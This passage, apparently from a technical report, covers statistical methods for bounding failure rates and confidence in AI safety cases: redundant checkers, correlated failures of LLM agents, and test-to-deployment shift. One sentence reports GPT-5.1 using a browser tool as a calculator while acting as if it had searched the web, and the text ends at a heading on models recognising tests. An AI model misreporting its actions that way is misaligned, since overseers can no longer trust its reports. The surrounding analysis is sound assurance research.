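- If one subclaim covers everything that another does, the assessor takes the higher confidence.
- Cumulative subclaims form a sequence in which each step depends on the earlier ones. The assessor multiplies the confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

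Testing and static analysis are diverse, so the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, and confidence rises to 99.5 per cent. The assessor then multiplies this figure by the confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result is about 89.5 per cent.

This is lower than the 95 per cent that testing alone provided. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that diversity adds little when its independence is in doubt, but the last multiplication seems to reduce the figure too much. It gives the testing no value if the two methods overlap, but their own rule for contained subclaims would still give 95 per cent in that case.

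Bloomfield and Rushby also apply the rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 per cent:

| Rule | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 55% |
| Product of confidences | 61% |
| Cumulative, with 89% and 95% for the later steps once the earlier ones succeed | 76% |
| Partitioned, with equal weights | 85% |
| Contained | 90% |
| Diverse | 99.7% |

The highest figure relies on independence, as the independence product does for redundant checkers. With two subclaims at 49 per cent confidence, the diverse rule gives 74 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49 to 98 per cent, depending on how much the subclaims overlap. When assessors do not know the overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternatives, which are the Fréchet bounds for a redundant system, to see how much the answer changes. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer treat every step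 of an argument as a series system.

### Confidence in a claim and the failure rate inside it

The failure rate in a claim such as "this system fails on at most 1 case in 1,000" is different from an assessor's confidence that the claim is true, and the complaint about low totals applies only to that confidence. When a claim includes a failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby expect the argument to include a calculation of that rate, using a theory suited to the system. Probability bounds analysis can be that theory.

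Their complaint is therefore a weak objection to adding the failure rates of components in a chain, because a chain does fail when any component fails. The complaint does apply to the Bonferroni rule, which adds the chances that separate confidence limits are wrong and so gave such high limits for long chains.

A more serious problem is that the interval may rest on a faulty argument. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this. If *P* is the confidence that the argument is correct, the overall risk is

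*P* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *P*) × (risk if it is not).

Suppose a calculation puts a system's failure probability at 0.001, just within the requirement, and assessors have 95 per cent confidence in the argument behind it. If the argument is wrong, they would expect a failure probability of 0.05. The overall failure probability is then about 0.0035, and nearly three quarters of it comes from the 5 per cent doubt. The conservative Bayesian bound with a ceiling on the failure probability follows the same pattern.

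### Implausible results from published methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a study for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve such techniques. They altered the inventors' published worked examples and checked whether the answers still made sense. Nine techniques gave implausible results, and the other three had no worked example suited to this kind of test.

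In one example with 21 hazards, making the evidence about one hazard strongly negative lowered support for the overall safety claim only from 0.80 to 0.77, and the method still accepted the argument. Graydon and Holloway then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence about it, and support fell to 0.08. Another method gave 86 per cent confidence that a system was safe even when confidence in the completeness of its hazard analysis was 0.1 per cent.

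Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their logical review would stop such arguments before anyone calculated a number. Their rules would also multiply by the confidence in the hazard analysis, reducing the 86 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. This reply is good when a subclaim is plainly false, but weaker when reviewers accept a doubtful one. With equal weights, nineteen subclaims at 99 per cent and one at 60 per cent average 97 per cent, but the chance that all twenty are true is at most 60 per cent.

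The Fréchet bounds avoid this masking because the upper limit for a series system is never below the upper limit for any of its components, but they still depend on how an analyst divides the problem. Suppose an analyst sorts component A's possible failures into ten kinds, sets a separate limit for each from the same 300 clean cases, and adds the limits. With the Bonferroni rule, the total is 0.175, about 18 times the limit of 0.0099 from counting all failures together. Both limits are valid, and they differ only because of the sorting.

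Graydon and Holloway also object more broadly that the inventors of these methods had hardly tested them. Most offered one example with a plausible answer. The exceptions were an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, and neither established that typical analysts would get trustworthy results. Few of the papers explained how much confidence would justify putting a system into service. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on such a method for that decision without strong, direct evidence that its results can be trusted.

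Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples but provide no such experiment. Unlike most of the twelve methods, probability bounds analysis has proofs that its intervals are correct when its inputs are, but those proofs do not show that analysts usually choose correct inputs.

### Trying it on frontier AI

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied the two older rules to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The main claim was that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Monitoring had to detect the attack within one day, staff had to revise the safety case within the next five, and the model had to go offline within one more. Each subclaim had a supporting assumption, and a fourth assumption linked the subclaims to the main claim, for seven parts in total.

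The researchers chose illustrative confidences, including 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the evidence behind the three subclaims. Adding the doubts left zero confidence in the claim, and multiplying the confidences gave about 20 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, each of the seven parts would need about 99.3 per cent. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify that much confidence in judgments about future events, and this argument was only a small piece of a full safety case.

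They suspected that the rules were partly responsible for the low confidence, because adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case can score worse. They also listed independence as an assumption of the sum of doubts, although that bound does not need it. But when Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example, they found that multiplication was the right rule, since each step depends on the one before. The low confidence therefore came from the inputs, and the new rules do not raise it. Better knowledge of the dependence would not help much either at the 95 per cent target, where the two older rules require almost the same confidence in each part.

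The numbers are no easier to obtain in more recent work. Barrett and colleagues, in a 2026 paper on understanding in safety decisions, judged their own example safety case too immature for confidence figures. They also cite an assessment of Google DeepMind's argument that an AI system lacks certain dangerous abilities. The assessment found that test results only weakly supported the stronger claims, such as that the system lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, report that the vast majority of analyses in this field are qualitative, and they expect many quantitative methods from other industries to struggle with frontier AI.

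### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) still uses numbers but argues against reducing them to a single probability. He recommends two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

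Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three faces hidden. One visible face has a star and the other two are blank. Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because one face is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because two faces are known to be blank and the other four could all have stars. The gap of 3/6 is ignorance about the hidden faces. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the visible faces. A fully visible die with two stars would also give 1/3, so the single number doesn't show how much is unknown.

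For this die, belief and plausibility also bound the probability. The hidden faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance of a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6, and probability bounds analysis would give the same interval. In the same terms, the c-box for component A gives a belief of 0.26 and a plausibility of 1 that A meets its requirement.

Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always bounds on a probability, particularly after an analyst combines sources that conflict. Suppose two experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 15 and 20 per cent, and both treat the remainder as evidence against one. Their weights for catastrophe multiply to 0.03 and their weights against it multiply to 0.68, which leaves 0.29 for combinations in which they contradict each other. Two common rules treat this conflict differently:

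| Rule | Treatment of the conflict | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | Discard it and rescale the rest | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Yager's | Count it as ignorance | 0.03 | 0.32 |

Dempster's rule gives equal lower and upper bounds, far below both experts' estimates. If either expert is right, the true probability lies outside these supposed bounds.

Both rules also assume that the experts provide independent evidence. If the experts have beliefs of 0.15 and 0.20 and no evidence against a catastrophe, either rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.32, by the same calculation as for diverse subclaims. But if both experts have read the same articles, the second may add no new evidence. Without the independence assumption, the combined belief could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.35. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends a technique that works more like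 an average.

He accepts that experts may be no more accurate about belief and plausibility than about probability. He mainly wants them to state separately how strong the evidence is on each side. This is most useful for unprecedented catastrophes, where there are no failures to count. For tested components, an analyst can derive much of the interval from data.

### What a verbal judgment hides

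Someone who uses probability bounds can reply that a wide interval at least shows how little is known, which a verbal judgment can hide. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where differing interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure. A reviewer who writes that two AI checkers provide "strong protection" risks the same misunderstanding, because one reader may assume that the checkers fail independently and another may not. The interval for the redundant pair in the running example, 0 to 0.0050, shows both readers that the tests are consistent with a pair that never fails and with one that fails five times as often as the requirement allows.

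This is a strong reply to anyone who would use words alone, but Bloomfield and Rushby also use numbers. They balance the example of the Bay of Pigs with that of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before the shuttle was lost, engineers were worried about how the rocket's rubber seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty. A wider interval would have helped only if the analyst had included the engineers' concern in the calculation. The interval in the running example likewise leaves out any doubts about the scorer or the test cases, and a decision-maker who sees only the interval would not know about them.

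## How often AI components fail together

For a redundant pair, the Fréchet upper bound on the probability that both components fail can be hundreds of times the product of their individual failure probabilities, which assumes independence. Testing the components separately cannot show which figure is closer to the true probability. If real components rarely fail on the same cases, the bound mostly reflects patterns of joint failure that never occur, but if they usually do, the bound is a fair estimate and the product is dangerously low.

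The shared fraction is the joint failure rate divided by the smaller of the two marginal failure rates. It is the fraction of the more reliable component's failures on which the other component also fails. It equals 1 at the Fréchet upper bound and the larger marginal rate under independence. In the running example, pooling the tests limited the redundant pair's failure probability to 0.0050, so the pair meets its requirement of 0.001 if the shared fraction is at most 0.20.

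### Why separately built parts fail together

Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that independently written programs will not, in general, fail independently.

They imagine the whole population of programmers who might have written the program. For each case *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of that population whose programs fail on *x*, so that a hard case has a high θ. Now pick two programs at random. On any one case, the choice of the first has no influence on the choice of the second, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the cases that arise in use gives:

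- one program fails with probability E(θ);
- both fail with probability E(θ²) = E(θ)² + Var(θ).

The first term of the second line is the independence product, and the second is the variance of difficulty between cases. The variance is zero, and the programs fail independently, only when every case is equally hard. The same identity appeared earlier for two valves with one unknown failure rate, where the variance described the analyst's ignorance and more data would reduce it. In this case the variance describes real differences between cases, so more testing will not reduce it.

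Suppose that half of all programs fail on each of 1 in 100 cases, and that none fail on the rest. On average, a program fails on 0.005 of cases, and two programs chosen at random fail together on 0.0025, which is 100 times the rate expected if they failed independently. The shared fraction is 0.5. It would be 1 if either all programs or none failed on each case.

Adding more programs to a vote does not always help. If 60 per cent of programs fail on a case, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails on it 65 per cent of the time, and a vote of five fails 68 per cent of the time.

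Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods, which may find different cases hard. With difficulties θ₁ and θ₂, the joint failure rate is

E(θ₁)E(θ₂) + Cov(θ₁, θ₂).

If cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than under independence. In the example, if each method's hard cases were a different 1 in 100, the two methods would never fail together. The theory therefore explains why independence is a poor default, but it doesn't determine how strong the dependence will be. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) review this research in *Modelling software design diversity* and conclude that assessors need to measure the actual dependence and that this is hard.

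The same reasoning applies to AI models. For two copies of one model, the relevant population is the model's possible runs. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will fail a given case on almost every run or on almost none, which brings the shared fraction closer to 1.

### Programs written by students and by AI agents

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defense system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random cases before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

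Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of cases, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Counting the pairs of programs that failed together shows more clearly where the truth lay between the two extremes. A case on which three programs fail counts as three joint failures, one for each pair. The published tables contain 4,550 joint failures across the 351 possible pairs. Independence would give about 128, and the Fréchet upper bounds for all the pairs add up to about 41,800. Joint failures were 36 times as common as under independence, but only 11 per cent as common as they could have been.

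Individual pairs varied widely around that average. One program failed on 71 cases, and a program from the other university failed on all 71 of them. Another failed on 323 cases, and again a single program from the other university failed on all of them. In both pairs, the rate of joint failure was at the Fréchet upper bound. But of the 90 cross-university pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed on the same case. An engineer who chose two of these programs based on their separate test records could have ended up at either extreme.

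Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that unusual mistakes may be easier to catch in debugging, leaving the common ones behind. Debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the remaining failures more alike, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off mathematically. If the remaining failures of AI components also become more alike, the shared fraction could rise as developers remove the failures their tests find.

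Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of inaccuracy. The original paper rejected independence only for one small program and left open whether the result extended to others.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts at the same specification. Forty-eight passed the 200-case acceptance test and were then tested on a million cases, where 27 never failed.

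Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times the 115 expected under independence. This ratio is lower than the students' ratio of ten, but it understates the dependence because one very faulty program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for most of the joint failures expected by chance. The pairs show much stronger dependence. In 121 of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases. Pairing programs from different agent systems made little difference. The failures were identical in 55 per cent of those pairs, compared with 65 per cent of pairs from the same system.

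Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can often contain them. This is a real error, not the result of an ambiguous specification or a faulty reference program.

However, the agents' programs were written less independently than the students'. The 23 models included successive releases from the same company, and each model wrote in all three languages. The models were probably also trained on much of the same text. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a team varies the tools that are easy to vary, which is the situation most AI developers are in.

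Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found that majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting the worst program, since the other 47 averaged 173 failures. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419.

### Two language-model agents on 18,000 tasks

Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose counts for two copies of one model appeared at the start, tested what difference the choice of model makes. They registered their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting the data. The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. The second ran another copy of Mistral Small, Ministral 8B from the same vendor, or Gemma 3 12B from a different one. Each combination handled 6,000 tasks such as applying a refund policy, adding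 up an order or checking a transaction against a limit.

Scoring by fixed code matters here because a language model scorer could misjudge both agents' answers in the same way and record joint failures that never happened.

The table includes a smaller fourth experiment in which Grok 4.5, a much stronger model, ran first and Mistral Small second:

| Second model compared with the first | Independence product | Measured joint failure rate | Fréchet upper bound | Shared fraction |
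|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 14.6% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 0.98 |
| Same vendor, smaller model | 19.9% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 0.97 |
| Different vendor | 14.0% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 0.90 |
| Different vendor, Grok 4.5 first | 0.10% | 1.74% | 1.74% | 1.00 |

In every row, the measured rate is far closer to the Fréchet upper bound than to the independence product. Although the upper bound describes an extreme case, it was a good approximation of the measured rates for these agents.

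The rows are harder to compare because the models differ in how often they fail as well as in how their failures coincide. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore rely on the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has passed. The ratio is 1 if the failures are independent, and a change in either agent's failure rate does not by itself alter it. It was about 784 for two copies of the same model, 131 for two models from one vendor and 107 for models from different vendors.

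The drop from the first figure to the other two was statistically clear, and it appeared again in two other arrangements of agents. The difference between 131 and 107 was not statistically clear. The registered hypothesis was that dependence would fall from agents using the same model to agents using different models from one vendor, and fall again when the models came from different vendors. Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the hypothesis failed at the second step, so changing vendors did not reliably reduce dependence once the models differed.

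Using different vendors may still have a modest effect that the experiment could not establish, since the odds ratio was somewhat lower for different vendors in all three arrangements. The experiment also tested only one substitute of each kind. Ministral 8B is both weaker than Mistral Small and different from it, and the design cannot separate the effects of these two properties. The paper discloses that the odds ratio was chosen as the main measure after the data had been seen.

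Someone choosing a second checker also needs to know how many of the first agent's failures it would avoid. A second copy of Mistral Small passed 8 per cent of the tasks that the first had failed, while Gemma passed 13 per cent and Ministral only 3 per cent. Using a different model weakened the statistical association between failures, but Ministral, the weaker substitute, was still less useful than a second copy. The paper's advice to diversify by model therefore needs the condition that the new model is about as capable as the old one.

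The experiment included a check for whether changes in the tasks or the provider's servers had caused the results. In one arrangement, three agents worked on the same task and a majority decided. Only one agent changed model between conditions, while the other two always ran Mistral Small. If the tasks or servers had caused the results, the dependence between the two unchanged agents would also have shifted. Bhardwaj and colleagues made 15 comparisons for this pair and found no significant change in any of them, though these are weaker evidence than 15 separate tests would be, because they apply five statistics to the same three sets of results.

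### Handoffs, easy tasks and rare failures

In the main experiment, the second agent received the first agent's work, so a mistake by the first could cause the second to fail even if they shared no weakness. Redundant checkers that work separately don't pass mistakes to each other in this way.

The arrangement with three agents helps separate these explanations, because its agents never saw one another's output. The two unchanged copies of Mistral Small both failed on 83 to 85 per cent of the tasks where either did, compared with 90 per cent in the handoff. This corresponds to a shared fraction of just over 0.9. Passing work along may have added to the overlap, but most of it was present without a handoff. The weakest association in the study, between two agents from different vendors working in parallel, still had an odds ratio of about 18.

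The failure rates are a more serious limitation. Each agent in the main experiment failed on 37 to 51 per cent of its tasks, which would be unacceptable for a safety check. With rates that high, the shared fraction would be between about 0.4 and 0.5 even if the agents failed independently. The tasks were also short and came from only six generators, with answers limited to 160 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If both models found the same one or two of the six kinds of task hard, that alone could explain much of the overlap. A more varied set of tasks might give a lower figure.

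Failures were much rarer in the experiment with Grok 4.5. Over 1,901 tasks, the first agent failed on 1.74 per cent and the second on 5.94 per cent. Both agents failed on 33 tasks, only the second failed on 80, and the first never failed alone. The paper reports that both failed on 29.2 per cent of the tasks where at least one did, which is the highest figure possible because the second agent failed more than three times as often as the first. If the agents had failed independently, there would have been about two joint failures.

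All 33 of the first agent's failures were therefore shared. By the formula for a clean run, the shared fraction is at least 0.91 with 95 per cent confidence. The agents were more reliable, but their failures were no closer to independent by this measure.

However, this was again a handoff, and nobody ran the same models in parallel. A capable first agent that fails may hand over something the second cannot repair. Failing on the same tasks is also the harmless kind of dependence for a chain. The system failed on 113 tasks, as many as the second agent did, which is the lowest failure rate that the agents' individual rates allowed. A similar experiment with a model from Meta as the first agent is inconclusive because it recorded only one joint failure and many responses were missing.

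The evidence on rare failures in parallel components comes mainly from the launch-interceptor programs. The joint failure rate for pairs of student-written programs averaged 11 per cent of the Fréchet upper bound, while more than half of the failing agent-written pairs had identical failures.

### Errors across many models

Most larger comparisons of models measure something other than the joint failure rate. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked twelve models to solve 224 programming problems in five languages. For each pair of programs written for the same problem, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if each program's failures fell at random among the tests. The overlap was significantly greater than expected by chance for 65.9 per cent of pairs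 on ordinary inputs, and for 71.8 per cent on inputs at the limits of what the problem permits, such as the largest allowed size.

The average overlap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7. For pairs of different models, the correlation ranged from about 0.3 (GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash) to about 0.8 (two of the weaker models). Changing the prompt had almost no effect, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. A majority vote of three programs achieved 43 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, or 27 per cent when one model wrote all three.

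Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that most models solved or that most could not attempt, and they compared programs only within each problem. Their results therefore leave out differences in difficulty between problems, which by Eckhardt and Lee's argument would add to the dependence in ordinary use. However, a few tests may expose the same fault, so overlap among tests can exaggerate how alike two programs are.

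*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one leaderboard they did so 60 per cent of the time, where guessing among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another, which covered 349 models and mostly had ten options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

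Two models can come from different vendors and still be far from independent. Google's Text Unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement linking the two models.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, and Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Both findings can be true, because Kim and colleagues only counted questions that both models got wrong. Their figure measures how similar the errors are, not how often both models err. Two accurate models might rarely fail together and still give the same wrong answer whenever they do. The distinction matters because a pair of checkers that each approve or reject a draft fails whenever both miss an error, but a system that accepts an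 answer when two models agree fails only when they make the same mistake.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of such a correlation can come from the events themselves. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The comparison with people suggests that the models have more in common than the events they forecast, but the correlation cannot be converted into a joint failure rate.

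In an intrusion-detection experiment, Li compared chains that used one model for both stages with chains that used two different models, and shuffled the pairing as a control. Sharing a model added no detectable dependence, and the remaining dependence appeared to come from cases that were hard at both stages. This seems to conflict with Bhardwaj and colleagues, who found that sharing a model mattered a great deal. The results may differ because Li's two stages answered different questions, so a shared model had less opportunity to repeat a mistake.

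Both results suggest looking for components that have difficulty with different cases, as Littlewood and Miller's covariance term implies. Yang (2026) reported in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* that a rule-based check and a model-based check erred almost independently, while two model-based checks did not.

Such a result would be hard to confirm for very reliable components. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates required of life-critical software, and that expert opinion is too weak to replace experiment. The running example requires only a shared fraction of at most 0.20, which is a much weaker condition. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, a tester would have to find 14 cases on which the more reliable component fails,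 and the other component would have to pass all of them. If the more reliable component fails on 1 case in 200, finding 14 failures takes about 2,800 cases, nearly as many as the 2,995 needed to count joint failures directly.

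## Whether test results carry over to use

Running two checkers on 2,995 cases without a joint failure bounds their joint failure rate only for cases of that kind. Every method so far has this restriction. The system's failure probability, however, depends on the cases that arise in use.

The running example assumed that each set of 300 cases was a random sample from actual use. Suppose instead that the suppliers tested on short, tidy requests, while customers send long, muddled ones on which A and B each fail 3 per cent of the time. If they always fail on the same requests, the redundant pair fails on 0.03 of cases, six times the limit of 0.0050. That limit allows for any dependence between A and B, but it relies on marginal failure rates measured on cases representative of actual use.

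Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, also argue that benchmark scores may not carry over to real tasks. A model that correctly answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real tasks are not drawn from it.

### Two ways to widen a limit

An analyst who can limit the difference between test cases and real ones can widen the interval to allow for it. One measure of this difference is the total variation distance. To find it, take any set of cases, compare its probability in the tests with its probability in use, and choose the set for which the two differ most. The cases on which a component fails are one such set, so

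failure probability in use ≤ failure probability in tests + total variation distance.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states the general lemma, which also covers components that fail only some of the time on a given case. If Spanish requests make up 2 per cent of the tests and 5 per cent of use, the distance between tests and use is at least 0.03, and the limit for component A rises from 0.0099 to at least 0.040.

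The other correction multiplies. If no kind of case is more than *B* times as common in use as in the tests, the cases on which A fails are at most *B* times as common too. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses this assumption for prediction intervals. Starting from 0.0099, the corrections give:

| Total variation distance | Limit for A | Largest ratio *B* | Limit for A |
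|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 1.5 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 2 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 5 | 0.050 |

The additive correction is of little use for rare failures. With it, even a component that never fails in tests cannot meet a requirement of 1 in 1,000 unless the distance is below 0.001. More testing helps with the multiplicative correction. If *B* is 2, A needs 5,990 clean cases instead of 2,995.

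But *B* is infinite if some kind of case occurs in use and never in the tests. The analyst can then choose a finite *B* and count every case of a kind whose ratio exceeds it as a failure. If those kinds make up 0.002 of use and *B* is 2 for the rest, the limit for A is 0.022.

Both corrections also work for a whole system, because they apply to any set of cases, including the set on which the system fails. If *B* is 2 for both components' tests, the redundant pair's limit rises from 0.0050 to 0.010.

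### Evidence for such a limit

In *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) apply the additive correction to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text. They point out that the inequality gives no number until someone justifies a limit on the distance, and that a small sample from use is not enough to justify one if real documents may be of any kind. A sample of 300 logged requests has about a 5 per cent chance of missing a kind of request that makes up 1 per cent of use, and a rarer kind, which could contain all of the failures, is even easier to miss.

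A good score on a general measure of similarity between testing and use doesn't guarantee that test results carry over either. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows this for two common measures, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance, by replacing 2 in every *N* cases with much worse ones. As *N* grows, both measures fall towards zero, yet the loss that occurs once in *N* cases can rise by any amount. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance below 0.001 only if the KL divergence is below about 0.000002.

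Sorting cases into classes is more practical. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes estimating how often each class occurs in use and reweighting existing test results to match. Suppose 270 of A's 300 clean cases were routine refunds and 30 were disputed ones, but disputed refunds make up 30 per cent of use. In the worst case, all of A's failures are on disputed refunds, where 30 clean cases limit the failure rate only to 0.095. The overall limit is then 0.3 × 0.095, or 0.0285. Testing more disputed refunds would lower it fastest. The calculation still assumes that the tested cases in each class resemble those in use.

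Some methods avoid directly comparing test cases with cases from use. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) measures the gap between a robot's performance scores in simulation and in reality, and adjusts the failure limit by that gap. Differences that don't affect the score don't matter, but the method requires knowing how large the gap can be. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) bounds a classifier's error using unscored cases from use, which are easy to collect, but its proof relies on a condition that an analyst can check only approximately.

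The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next reply. An automatic grader counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and later in real use of the newer model. The rates forecast from the simulated replies were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. If the same factors applied to component A, its limit would rise to between 0.02 and 0.05.

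The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, with a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 and an actual rate of 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real service. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers believe they have since fixed the main cause. But errors of this kind violate an assumption behind both corrections, that a component behaves the same way on the same case in a test and in use.

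These factors describe one company's chat models and exclude traffic from business customers and software developers, as well as conversations with attached files. An outside assessor has less data. When the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Missing results

Some test runs produce nothing to score. Bhardwaj and colleagues planned 2,000 handoffs with a model from Meta as the first agent, but 1,365 gave no usable output, nearly all because the model returned an empty answer. The model failed once in the other 635, a rate of 0.0016. To apply that rate to all 2,000 runs, an analyst has to assume that the missing runs would have failed as rarely as the others.

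If each missing output could have been either a pass or a failure, these runs had between 1 and 1,366 failures, which puts the failure rate between 0.0005 and 0.68. Like the Fréchet bounds, this interval can narrow only with more information. Bhardwaj and colleagues think that whether an output is missing may well depend on the result, since a model that returns no text might also have failed the task, and they treat the 635 results as descriptive only.

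Whether the test results carry over to use may depend partly on how failure is defined. If an empty answer counts as a failure for the customer, the failure rate is at least 0.68. If the answers were empty only because the test limited their length, and the deployed system has no such limit, they provide no evidence about use.

Even a small share of missing results matters when failures are rare. With Grok 4.5 as the first agent, 99 of 2,000 runs were missing and the model failed on 33 of the rest, so the worst-case interval for its failure rate runs from 0.017 to 0.066. Almost all of the missing runs were lost because the provider limited requests, which probably had nothing to do with whether the model would have failed, so one can reasonably argue for leaving them out. For component A, counting three missing results among the 300 as failures would raise the upper limit from 0.0099 to 0.026.

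Salako and Muhammad use a similar rule for incomplete failure records. If an assessor knows that a classifier failed twice but not whether the failures were false alarms or missed dangers, they calculate the confidence for every possible split and report the lowest.

### Changed versions

When a supplier replaces the model inside A, the 300 clean cases come from tests of the old version. An analyst can still use them by assuming that the new version fails at most *c* times as often, which gives a limit of *c* × 0.0099, but the old tests provide no evidence about *c*.

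Williams and colleagues tested the simplest assumption, that misbehavior rates stay the same from one model to the next. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the rates of 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior changed by less than a factor of 1.5. Simulation predicted the new rate more closely than the old rate did for 11 of the 20, but it was no better on average. Old rates can therefore be reasonable forecasts, but they are not safe upper limits. GPT-5.1 used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, a new kind of misbehavior that earlier models' failure rates would not have predicted.

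A system can also change while its model stays the same. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one type of software flaw. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71 per cent. They also object to using today's results to declare later, more capable models safe. They find little support for the assumptions behind this practice, which are that warning signs exist, that testers can measure them, and that they appear before the danger does.

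Old tests have a stronger claim to count when the component is an exact copy and receives the same kinds of input. They can also count when the analyst measures the change. Suppose A is a filter that accepts or rejects each case. A new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two give different verdicts, so

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + probability of different verdicts.

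If the two versions agree on all 3,000 cases from use, the 97.5 per cent limit on disagreement is 0.0012. Adding A's 97.5 per cent limit of 0.0122 gives a limit of 0.0134 for the new version. Nobody has to score the 3,000 cases, which saves most of the work. This method would not help with a model that writes text, because two versions rarely produce the same words.

### Models that recognize tests

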